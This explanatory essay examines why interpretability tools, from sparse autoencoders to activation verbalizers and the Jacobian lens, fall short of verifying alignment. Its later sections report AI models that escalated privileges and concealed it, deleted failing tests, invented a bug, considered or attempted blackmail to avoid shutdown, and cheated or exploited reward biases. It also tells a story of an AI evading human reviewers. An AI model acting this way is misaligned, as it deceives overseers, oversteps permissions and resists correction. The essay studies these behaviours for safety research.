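# Why alignment pessimists think interpretability is far from verifying that an AI is aligned

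## What interpretability researchers read inside a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. A neural network is a program that does a lot of simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into such lists, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every word fragment that could come next.

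A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are fixed by training and determine how the network processes any input. Activations are the numbers the network produces while processing a particular input. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 3 and 4, it computes 2×3 − 1×4 = 2 and passes the 2 to the next layer. (In the simplest designs, it passes on zero if the sum is negative, a rule called ReLU.) When the network processes a different text, the neuron's inputs and output change, but its weights stay the same.

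Developers set a neural network's weights by training it, not by hand. They start with random weights, have the network predict the next fragment of some text, measure the error, and let an algorithm adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions the network works, but nobody has decided what any particular weight is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, states that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of its examples is a small network that learned clock arithmetic, which is addition that starts again from zero past some limit. Researchers worked out only afterwards that the network did this with a Fourier transform, using sines and cosines.

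Researchers can measure the numbers inside a neural network, but they lack a way to translate them into something a person can understand. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, pointed out in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input. Neuroscientists can't do that with a brain.

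### Why single neurons mislead

Most neurons in a neural network don't stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. Researchers call such a direction a feature when it tends to appear with some nameable concept. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, the activations at any moment are two numbers, which you can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Two concepts fit easily, one along each axis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues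 (2022) studied very small networks that had to store more concepts than that. They report that the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare concepts is three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart, pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle.

Suppose the concepts are cat, bread and chair, and their arrows are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the text is only about a cat, the activations are (1, 0). The network's reading for each concept is how far the activations point along that concept's arrow (the dot product). The reading is 1 for cat and −0.5 for both bread and chair. Elhage and colleagues use the term "interference" for false signals like the −0.5, which arise because the concepts share the same space. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the final readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the text is about a cat and some bread, the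 two arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right concepts at half strength. If all three concepts are present, the arrows cancel, so the activations and all three readings are zero.

So the scheme is worthwhile only if the concepts rarely coincide. If each of the three turns up independently in 5% of texts, exactly one is present in about 13.5% of texts and two or more in only about 0.7%, so the network gains a third concept and only occasionally blurs concepts together. Elhage and colleagues observed this pattern in toy networks. When all the concepts were always present, the networks kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. As the concepts became rarer, the networks packed in more of them. The triangle also explains the confusing neurons. The first of the two neurons moves for cat, bread and chair, so anyone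 who watched only that neuron would conclude that it stood for nothing in particular.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Sharkey and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful.

Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time trying to train networks without superposition, then gave up. A one-neuron example shows why. Suppose the network receives one of four equally likely signals, A, B, C or D, each calling for a different next word, and the neuron can only fire or stay silent. The standard penalty for guessing evenly among *k* words is ln *k*. If the neuron fires only for A, the network is right a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, so the average penalty is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses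 between two words, and the penalty is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the penalty, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though one neuron firing for two signals is not superposition. Researchers who want units with clearer meanings have to extract them from the network after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The sparse autoencoder dominated this work from 2023. It is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on eight billion snapshots of activations from a 512-neuron layer, the only such layer in the language model they studied. They tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and studied one of 4,096 most closely. A separate team had just applied the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*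 (2023).

Let *x* be one snapshot, a list of *n* activations (here *n* = 512), and let *m* be the number of features in the dictionary (here *m* = 4,096). The autoencoder first encodes the snapshot:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

The result *f* is a list of *m* numbers, each showing how strongly one feature is present. *W<sub>e</sub>*, the encoder, is an *m* × *n* table of weights. The list *b<sub>d</sub>* contains *n* numbers and starts out as a typical snapshot, so that the encoder works on differences from what is typical. The list *b<sub>e</sub>* contains one number per feature. Where that number is negative, the feature stays at exactly zero unless its signal is strong enough to overcome it, which is why most features are off at any given moment.

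The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the snapshot from the features alone:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

*W<sub>d</sub>* is the decoder, a table of *n* × *m* weights. Each of its *m* columns has length one and is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt snapshot *x̂* is a sum of directions, each weighted by how active its feature was. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

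$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_1\Big)$$

Here *X* is the collection of snapshots and |*X*| is the number of snapshots. The first term inside the brackets is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the snapshot and its rebuilt version. (Bricken and colleagues average this error over the *n* entries, which only changes which λ is suitable.) The second term is the density penalty, the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The columns of *W<sub>d</sub>* must have length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column to match.

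The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. With three arrows in two dimensions, the cat snapshot (1, 0) equals 1 × cat. It also equals 2 × cat + 1 × bread + 1 × chair, because the three arrows cancel when added in equal parts. Infinitely many such combinations reconstruct the snapshot perfectly. The density penalty is λ for the first combination and 4λ for the second, so training favors the one with a single active feature.

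Neither term of the autoencoder's loss measures meaning. Researchers are betting that concepts in the world are sparse, so that a sparse code will line up with them. They name the features afterwards, by reading the texts on which each feature is most active and by removing it to see how the model's predictions change. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but reported that they had not yet found a satisfactory one. The features that they and others published in 2023 and 2024 still caused excitement, but researchers have since documented serious shortcomings in the method.

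A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one chosen concept in the activations, so it can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Steering means strengthening or suppressing a feature or direction while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable task. Most circuit results are local, meaning that they explain what a model did on a specific example. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, distinguish graphs that give this kind of explanation from a global analysis that would let researchers reason about the model more broadly, which they treat as still to be achieved.

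Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a layman's survey from 2026, covers a newer tool, activation verbalizers, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. They are far easier to use than a dictionary of features, but they are black boxes themselves and tend to guess when they can't interpret an activation.

### What Olah hoped for

Chris Olah, a co-author of both the superposition and the autoencoder papers, was arguing for this research on safety grounds well before either paper existed. The fullest early account of his argument is a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches humans across most kinds of thinking.) Hubinger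 stressed that the post was his own interpretation.

The first benefit he listed was that interpretability gives developers a mulligan. They can examine what a model has learned before releasing it, and if they find something dangerous, they can throw the model away and try again. Olah's team was practising for this with an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example to make it classify any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that auditors who could win this game reliably would also get better at catching problems that nobody had planted.

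This relied on Olah's bet that very strong interpretability is possible at all, which many of his colleagues in AI safety did not share. He imagined something like running a compiler backwards to turn a network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. He had found that better image models tended to have crisper concepts than worse ones, and he expected the trend to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien. If so, the tools would work well up to AGI and perhaps not far beyond it. Hubinger was somewhat more hopeful, since he thought an overseer with AI assistance might keep up for longer. He also said the mulligan depends on the AI not actively trying to deceive the tools.

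### The pessimists, the moderates and the argument

The pessimists think that building superhuman systems with anything like current methods would probably end in catastrophe. The best known work at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it and has written about the danger for more than two decades. Nate Soares, its president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with him. Soares told the online magazine Persuasion that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody dies. The AI need not be hostile. He explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if such systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends.

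In his 2022 list of dangers, which MIRI hosts on its website, Yudkowsky is pessimistic about what researchers can do in the time they have, when the first serious failure leaves nobody to try again. He does not demand mathematical proof of safety, as people often assume alignment pessimists do. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some decisive task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks developers are not on course to manage even that. He considers the problem solvable in principle, and writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

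The moderates are harder to define because they have no institute or manifesto of their own. They take the risk of catastrophe seriously but think people can plausibly manage it with imperfect tools. Olah, as Hubinger's post describes him, is one of them. Sharkey and colleagues reason similarly when they suggest that even shallow descriptions, which only track correlations, could flag worrying processes inside a model. They also concede that the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it meets most of its goals. Hardly anyone on either side thinks present tools can verify that an AI is aligned, that is, establish with high confidence that it has no goal that would lead it to seriously harm people. The two sides disagree about how far away such verification is and how useful less capable tools are.

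The pessimists' argument has six premises. (1) What matters about an advanced AI is its goal, meaning whatever makes it choose actions because they lead to some outcome, and a tool that shows which concepts a network uses does not show what its goal is. (2) The celebrated results cover too little of what happens inside a model to justify much hope. (3) Verification requires ruling out every dangerous goal, and a search that finds none has not done so. (4) If developers train a model until their detectors find no dangerous thinking, they are partly selecting for dangerous thinking that the detectors miss. (5) A superhuman system would use concepts and consider options that its overseers don't have, and a sharp gain in ability could defeat several safeguards at once, so methods that worked on weaker models may fail when they matter most. (6) Discovering that a model has a bad goal does not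 tell anyone how to build one with a good goal, and competitors may not wait while the discoverers work that out. Premise 3 is enough on its own to prevent a search that finds nothing from counting as verification, and premise 6 would still matter even if every search were perfect.

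## The difference between finding a feature and reading a goal

In September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions from a group of invited guests in an online chat. According to the transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), one guest asked how he felt about the AI safety community, and he replied that almost everybody in it was avoiding the hard problems. He made an exception for Olah, whom he credited with work on a path to something important, but he expected Olah to get "far too little done far too late". When a dangerous AI arrived, he predicted, researchers would point to an interesting pattern in the attention of layer 47, when what everyone needed to know was "okay but was the AGI plotting to kill us or not". (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model, while processing one word, draws on earlier ones. Researchers can map which words it drew on.)

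Yudkowsky made the same point in item 25 of the 2022 list on MIRI's website, where he wrote that graphs of attention don't help determine whether a system was planning to kill people. In item 17, he gives a reason why this is hard to determine. Developers train a system by scoring its outward behaviour, and he writes that they have no general way to put a particular property inside it or verify that it is there. A system with a bad goal could behave well on purpose.

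Researchers have since moved well past attention maps, to features and activation verbalizers. Judging whether any of this answers Yudkowsky's question requires distinguishing three claims that people easily confuse: that a model represents something, that it believes something, and that it pursues something.

### Representing, believing and pursuing

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that all their pain has gone.

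A chatbot represents the concept of danger if some pattern in its activations tends to appear when danger is relevant, and the rest of the network uses that pattern. The second condition matters because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. Researchers can test whether the network uses the pattern by changing it and seeing whether the output changes as they would expect for that concept. On its own, a concept such as "dangerous" is not a claim that could be true or false.

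The chatbot believes that the dose is dangerous if it represents that whole claim, which could be true or false, and relies on it in different tasks. If researchers reverse the claim, everything that depends on it should change together, including the chatbot's answer to a direct question, the conclusions it draws and the advice it gives. (Belief in this sense concerns what a system does with information. It implies nothing about whether the system has experiences.)

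A chatbot pursues an outcome if it chooses actions because they lead to that outcome, including in situations unlike its training. If one route is blocked, it should look for another. If it comes to believe a different action would work better, it should choose that one.

The standard formula for choice under uncertainty keeps beliefs and goals in separate places:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

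Here *a* is an action and *o* is a possible outcome. *P*(*o* | *a*) is how likely the system thinks the outcome is if it takes the action, and *U*(*o*) is how much it values the outcome. The formula gives the action with the highest total. *P* represents the system's beliefs and *U* represents its goal.

Suppose a chatbot can either warn a user about a dangerous dose or stay silent, and believes the chance of serious harm is 10% if it warns and 60% if it doesn't. If it values harm at −1 and no harm at 0, warning scores −0.1 and silence scores −0.6, so it warns. A second chatbot with the same beliefs values harm at +1, so warning scores 0.1, silence scores 0.6, and it stays silent. Both have the same feature for danger and the same beliefs about the dose, just as a poisoner and a nurse both have to know which doses are lethal. Researchers who had read only features and beliefs could not tell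 the two chatbots apart. Watching a chatbot's behavior wouldn't settle what it values either, because one that values only a good score from its graders, and believes they like warnings, would also warn the user.

A language model may not contain anything as simple as *U*. Its goal could be spread across many weights, change with context, or be too incoherent to count as a goal. Researchers therefore don't know where to look for it.

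### Deep Blue and the car differential

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their view of the gap in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They support interpretability research. They write that a decade ago they urged a major philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way, and that they would do the same today.

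Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could say what every number in it meant, that it meant nothing else, and, with some confidence, how changing it would change the program's play. Someone who has found a feature in a language model knows much less, more like a biochemist who suspects that a protein has a role in Parkinson's disease. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that all interpretability work so far has reached less than a thousandth of the Deep Blue standard, though they admit they didn't calculate the figure.

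The Deep Blue standard is too strict a requirement for verifying alignment, since people often work out what somebody wants without understanding any of that person's neurons. The comparison is more useful as an example of an easy case. Deep Blue's engineers wrote a function that scored chess positions, and a search that looked for moves leading to high scores. Anyone could find the program's goal by reading the scoring function, which served as *U*. Nobody writes such a function for a language model, and no researcher has shown whether a language model has an equivalent or where it would be.

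Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that interpretability researchers usually study activations rather than weights. They describe this as asking what an AI is thinking but not the harder question of why. This matters for goals because activations last only as long as one input. If a model's activations contain the concept of leverage while it reads an email, that is a fact about the model and that email. A goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next has to be in the weights, since nothing else persists. Researchers can infer a lasting disposition from activations recorded on thousands of inputs, and the inference can be good, but it covers only the kinds of input they tried.

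Yudkowsky and Soares's last comparison is with a car's differential, the mechanism that lets the two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds in a bend. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an account in terms of quantum fields would be true but useless. They think knowing everything about a network's transistors, weights, activations and training algorithm is like having the quantum-field account: it explains the system completely in one sense, but still leaves you perplexed when the AI does something unexpected. This is a good argument against the view that access to every number in a network amounts to understanding it. It is weaker against research on features and circuits, which tries to find the network's equivalent of gears.

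### Deception without a deceptive thought

Soares's argument about what he calls deep deceptiveness would apply even if researchers identified many of the mechanisms inside a model. In deep deceptiveness, a system ends up deceiving people even though none of the habits of thought that led it there is deceptive.

He explains it with a story about an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory with human staff. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has learned to drop any thought that looks like a step towards deceiving someone. While checking a long batch of instructions for flaws, the AI notices that long batches come back disproportionately late. They are late because staff read them and decide whether to reject them. The AI has no memory of any rejection, so it extrapolates from the delays and concludes that this batch has a more than 1%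 chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years.

The AI tries to avoid the delay. Whenever its reasoning gets close to the staff and their reviews, the learned reflex cuts the thought off. Another part of the AI, which restarts stalled reasoning, detects the interruptions and tries a technique that has worked on strategy games and network routing. It restates the problem as a graph, a set of points joined by weighted lines, and searches for a path to the desired state. The points represent staff, and the weights represent how carefully each person tends to check the AI's work. The search returns a plan to send a dozen small requests, then the long batch on a particular weekday. The plan gets the instructions past the reviewers without triggering the reflex, which was never trained to detect deception in a graph.

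Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real AI reasoning to be stranger and less human. He also warns that deception is only one example of a broader problem. He argues that deceptiveness can come from general problem-solving habits applied to a fact about the laboratory, which is that getting past the staff would serve the AI's immediate objective. A system that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to find this one. The habits include checking a plan for flaws, looking at a problem from another angle and translating it into an easier form. Nobody would want to remove them from a capable AI, and no researcher would label them "deception".

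If Soares is right, researchers could label every feature in a network correctly and still miss the deception, because it lies in how the steps fit together and what they bring about. He thinks people could prevent this in principle, but only with a deep understanding of which patterns of thought an AI has and how it combines them. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who read a draft, asked why a blocked line of thought would reappear as an exotic graph problem rather than something more mundane. Soares agreed that this was a fair question. The answer matters because overseers would have a better chance of spotting a mundane detour.

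### Turning a risk feature up and down

A feature's label can be accurate and still not tell you what the model will do. The system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, gives an example. It describes a session in which the model was searching for login credentials in /proc, a part of the Linux operating system that exposes information about running programs. Anthropic's researchers took a sparse-autoencoder feature they had labelled "unsafe and risky code", suppressed or amplified it to different degrees, and had the model continue the session many times. A language model then judged how often Mythos Preview kept searching and how often it refused to go on.

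Suppressing the feature made the model less reckless in this experiment, the opposite of what one would expect if the feature served as a warning. With the feature turned down, the model didn't consider /proc and went about its task by ordinary means. Moderate amplification also reduced the search, but because the model flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. Anthropic adds, without showing the data, that in some other settings moderate amplification made the bad action more frequent, and stronger amplification made it rarer again as refusals became more common.

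Anthropic believes that the feature carries both the idea of the risky action and a negative connotation. On this account, a little more of the feature makes the idea more salient and the model more likely to act on it, but at high strength the negative connotation engages "a guilt/refusal circuit" that overrides the action. Here is how that could work, with made-up numbers. Suppose the model takes the risky action whenever the idea comes up and it doesn't refuse. With the feature suppressed, the idea comes up in 10% of runs and the model never refuses, so it acts in 10%. With moderate amplification, the idea comes up in 70% and the model refuses in 20% of those, so it acts in 56%. With strong amplification, the idea comes up in 90% and the model refuses in 95% of those, so it acts in 4.5%.

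As evidence for the negative connotation, Anthropic compared the feature with directions that represent emotions. The ten most similar were all unpleasant and agitated, and the closest three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the similarity is weak, since those three have a cosine of 0.13 with the feature, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean the same direction. The account of the two jobs is a plausible reading of the steering results, but Anthropic did not trace it through the network.

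The label "unsafe and risky code" is equally accurate at every strength of the feature. An observer who sees the feature active learns that the model has the concept, and perhaps that it believes the code is risky. The label doesn't show whether the model is about to do the risky thing or refuse, because that depends on how the rest of the network responds to the feature. The experiment also falls well short of the Deep Blue standard. IBM's engineers could predict roughly how changing a number would change the program's play, while Anthropic calls the effect of amplifying the feature counterintuitive.

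Inferring intent from emotional labels is just as hard. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary that appears to draw on the same system card, reports that amplifying peaceful or relaxed directions made the model deliberate less and act more destructively, while amplifying frustration or paranoia did the opposite. If this second-hand account is right, an overseer who took calm as a good sign would have been wrong. Negative emotions don't guarantee caution either. In tests where the model repeatedly failed a task, Anthropic saw representations of desperation build up, then drop once the model cheated.

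### Tools that answer in sentences

Labels are also weak because they omit how concepts relate to each other. "Code", "detection" and "avoid" could describe a model avoiding code that fails detection, or one writing code to avoid detection. Several newer tools produce sentences, which can express the difference.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) surveys methods for describing a model's activations in words. One method inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model describe it. Another trains a model to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in place of the list of features: one component describes the activations in writing, and another rebuilds them from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction gets worse,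 so training pushes the relevant information into the text. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every sentence in the description is true, and the paper warns that all of these methods take more compute than simpler ones.

Anthropic used a tool of this kind, an activation verbalizer, on Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, an earlier version of the model needed to edit files it had no permission to edit. It put code into a configuration file that would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and it made the code disable itself afterwards. The model added a comment with an innocent explanation, that disabling the code would keep later file comparisons clean. The verbalizer described the activations at that point as "cleanup to avoid detection", and sparse-autoencoder features for strategic manipulation and concealment were also active.

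This comes much closer to reading a purpose than a list of features does. The act had an innocent explanation and a guilty one, and two tools that work differently both supported the guilty one. The deception was also not deep in Soares's sense, since the thought of avoiding detection was present in the model. But "avoid detection" is a purpose within one session. The verbalizer's sentence is consistent with a model that hides a workaround to finish the task, to get a good grade, or to pursue something that extends far beyond the session.

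The tools also sometimes disagree, and the absence of a feature is hard to interpret. In one training session, Anthropic told the model to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files, and the model deleted a test file that its fix had broken. It never mentioned grading, but on about 10% of the tokens (word fragments) the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. In a separate case, a search query by the model accidentally returned the answer to its task. No concerning features were active as it wrote the query, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the query was an accident. Both conclusions are reasonable, but Anthropic gives more weight to the absence of a feature in the second case. Anthropic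 also didn't test whether the hidden reasoning about graders affected what the model did.

Verbalizers do better with beliefs. The belief Anthropic studied most was that the model was being tested. Its researchers applied the verbalizer at the start of each model turn in automated safety audits that did not mention testing. In 83.0% of turns they found no sign that the model believed it was being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed that belief, which in most cases the model never voiced. In 465 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside the company, containing about 2,700 turns, they found unvoiced awareness in only seven. A probe for the same belief agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

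In one of the audits, the model played a shopping assistant on a darknet market and refused to help a user buy weapons-grade uranium. Its visible reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the verbalizer's output included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Anthropic therefore had decent evidence of how the model interpreted the situation, but no evidence of why it refused. It might have refused because it objected to nuclear proliferation, because it believed someone was grading it, or both.

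Anthropic suppressed directions associated with being tested or monitored in an earlier version of the model. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted help with something harmful. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Some of the model's good behaviour evidently depended on a belief about its situation, but Anthropic learned this by changing the belief and observing what the model did.

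### The words a model is ready to say

The team that surveyed these tools also built a cheaper one, which it calls the Jacobian lens. For any activation in the middle of a network, the lens returns a ranked list of the words that this activation disposes the model to say, either now or later in the text. Let *h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> be the list of activations at layer ℓ while the model processes token *t*. The researchers nudge these activations slightly, measure how the nudge changes the activations at the final layer, and average the result:

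$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over starting positions *t*, all the later positions *t′* and 1,000 prompts. It matters because on any single prompt a nudge may raise the odds of a word for reasons peculiar to that prompt. If an increase of 0.1 in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 in one context and by 0.4 in another, the slopes are 2 and 4, and the lens works with 3. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and then apply the network's own last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

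$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

*W<sub>U</sub>* is the table that produces the scores, and norm and softmax only rescale the numbers. Each token gets its own direction in the activations. The team calls the combinations of a few of these directions (usually no more than 25) the J-space, and finds that they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The team compares the J-space with the "global workspace" of a theory in neuroscience. In that theory, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once and handles the rest automatically.

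In the team's own Tylenol example, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the model was still reading the user's sentence. For a safe dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe" and "safely".

The strongest results concern intermediate steps that a model uses without writing them down. When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts of this type, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Over 90 prompts, the team also used a separate method to find the direction for each unspoken concept, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of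 trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. The outside figure fell to 6% when the team stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

The lens can also show short-range plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", it showed that the model had already chosen "fight" as its rhyme. When the team replaced that planned rhyme with "light", the model also changed an earlier word, ending the couplet with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". A model that changes an earlier word to reach a later one is pursuing something, though only within a single line of verse.

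Yet one of the team's experiments shows that even a belief isn't always a single thing in a model. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When the researchers asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence they had inserted. Results were similar across eight passages. The processes that answered questions relied on the altered claim, while those that wrote the text relied on something else. Overseers who read the J-space would learn what the model was ready to state and reason from, but that isn't always what governs its behaviour.

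### Blackmail, and two models with bad goals

The team tried the lens on a well-known test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", "blackmail" and "scandal", then "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". Just before the model began to reply, it showed "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". The unaltered model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, though anyone watching for a plot would have raised the alarm at these words. They showed that the model had recognised an opportunity and a threat, and had perhaps weighed coercion as a response.

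The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional", so the team removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The model then stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. In most of the others it still declined on ethical grounds. This result is valuable for safety because it revealed a tendency that ordinary testing had missed. The lens showed the belief that was holding the tendency back, but the researchers learned about the tendency itself by removing that belief and measuring how the model then behaved, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

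One experiment came closer to reading a preference directly. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then forced its reply to begin with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the lens showed "BUT" in capitals, much more strongly than when the team forced the preferred option, a factual error or a mistake about someone else's preference. The model voiced no objection, and in 88% of cases it argued for the option it had rejected. So the J-space can register that a choice goes against a model's preferences even when the model doesn't object, but the researchers already knew those preferences because they had asked.

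The most direct test of goal-reading used two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The lens team compared four versions of it: a clean version, one trained on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, one that had then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and one that had gone through safety training after that. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the team forced the reply to start with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared among the lens's top ten. For a request to write a credit-card number checker, the lens showed "code", "request" and "prompt" in the clean version, and words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the other three. The pattern held across the 40 requests, with essentially none of the counted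 words appearing in the clean version.

This is an impressive screening result, because nothing in the requests invited deception. Whether the lens had detected a goal is less clear. The words were already common in the version that had read about cheating but had not yet gone through the coding training. They became more frequent after that training, so the disposition to cheat probably contributed. But an auditor who didn't know a model's history would have trouble telling whether it had only absorbed a lot about cheating or intended to cheat. The words didn't appear on requests unrelated to coding, which fits a model that misbehaves only in code.

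Marks and colleagues had trained the other model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Human teams had earlier tried to uncover the model's hidden objective in an audit. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies to all kinds of requests, including "What is 17 times 23?", but never did so in a comparison model without the objective. An older technique, the logit lens, found neither word. These results partly answer the objection that activations reveal only what a model is processing at the moment, since words that appear whatever the question probably reflect something lasting in the model.

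The two words don't show what the model's objective is. They appeared among ordinary ones like "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and a model that tried to avoid biased rewards might also produce them. The team concedes that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts fit together. Its researchers also knew what was wrong with each model when they decided which words to count, an advantage that an auditor looking for an unknown goal would lack.

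Yudkowsky's 2021 question, taken literally, was whether an AI was plotting, and researchers have a fair chance of answering that for current models with the newer tools. If a model is working out a scheme that it could put into words, on an input that researchers are watching, a verbalizer or the lens will often show signs of it. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one, the lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before its text mentioned deception. But verifying alignment requires knowing what a model would pursue on inputs that nobody has watched, and the tools have provided clues about that mostly to researchers who already knew the answer.

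*Verbalizable Representations* stops short of claiming that watching the J-space would be enough to verify alignment, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there. A plan whose central concept has no single-token name might not show up clearly, and a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced until it becomes routine might never enter the J-space. The researchers found a harmless example of such a routine when they asked Claude to continue passages with lines of a fixed width. Claude broke its lines in about the right place, which required keeping track of their length, but no number appeared in the lens until the researchers asked a question that depended on the count.

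## Why pessimists treated the results of 2023 and 2024 as weak evidence

Well before verbalizers or the Jacobian lens existed, people hoped to read an AI's goals. Much of that hope began with two Anthropic papers on sparse autoencoders, published in October 2023 and May 2024. In late 2024, Transluce, a small independent research lab, added another striking result by tracing a model's mistake about two numbers to its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares celebrate work of this kind but think it has barely begun to close the gap. Whether they are right depends on how likely such results were in any case, as well as how good they are.

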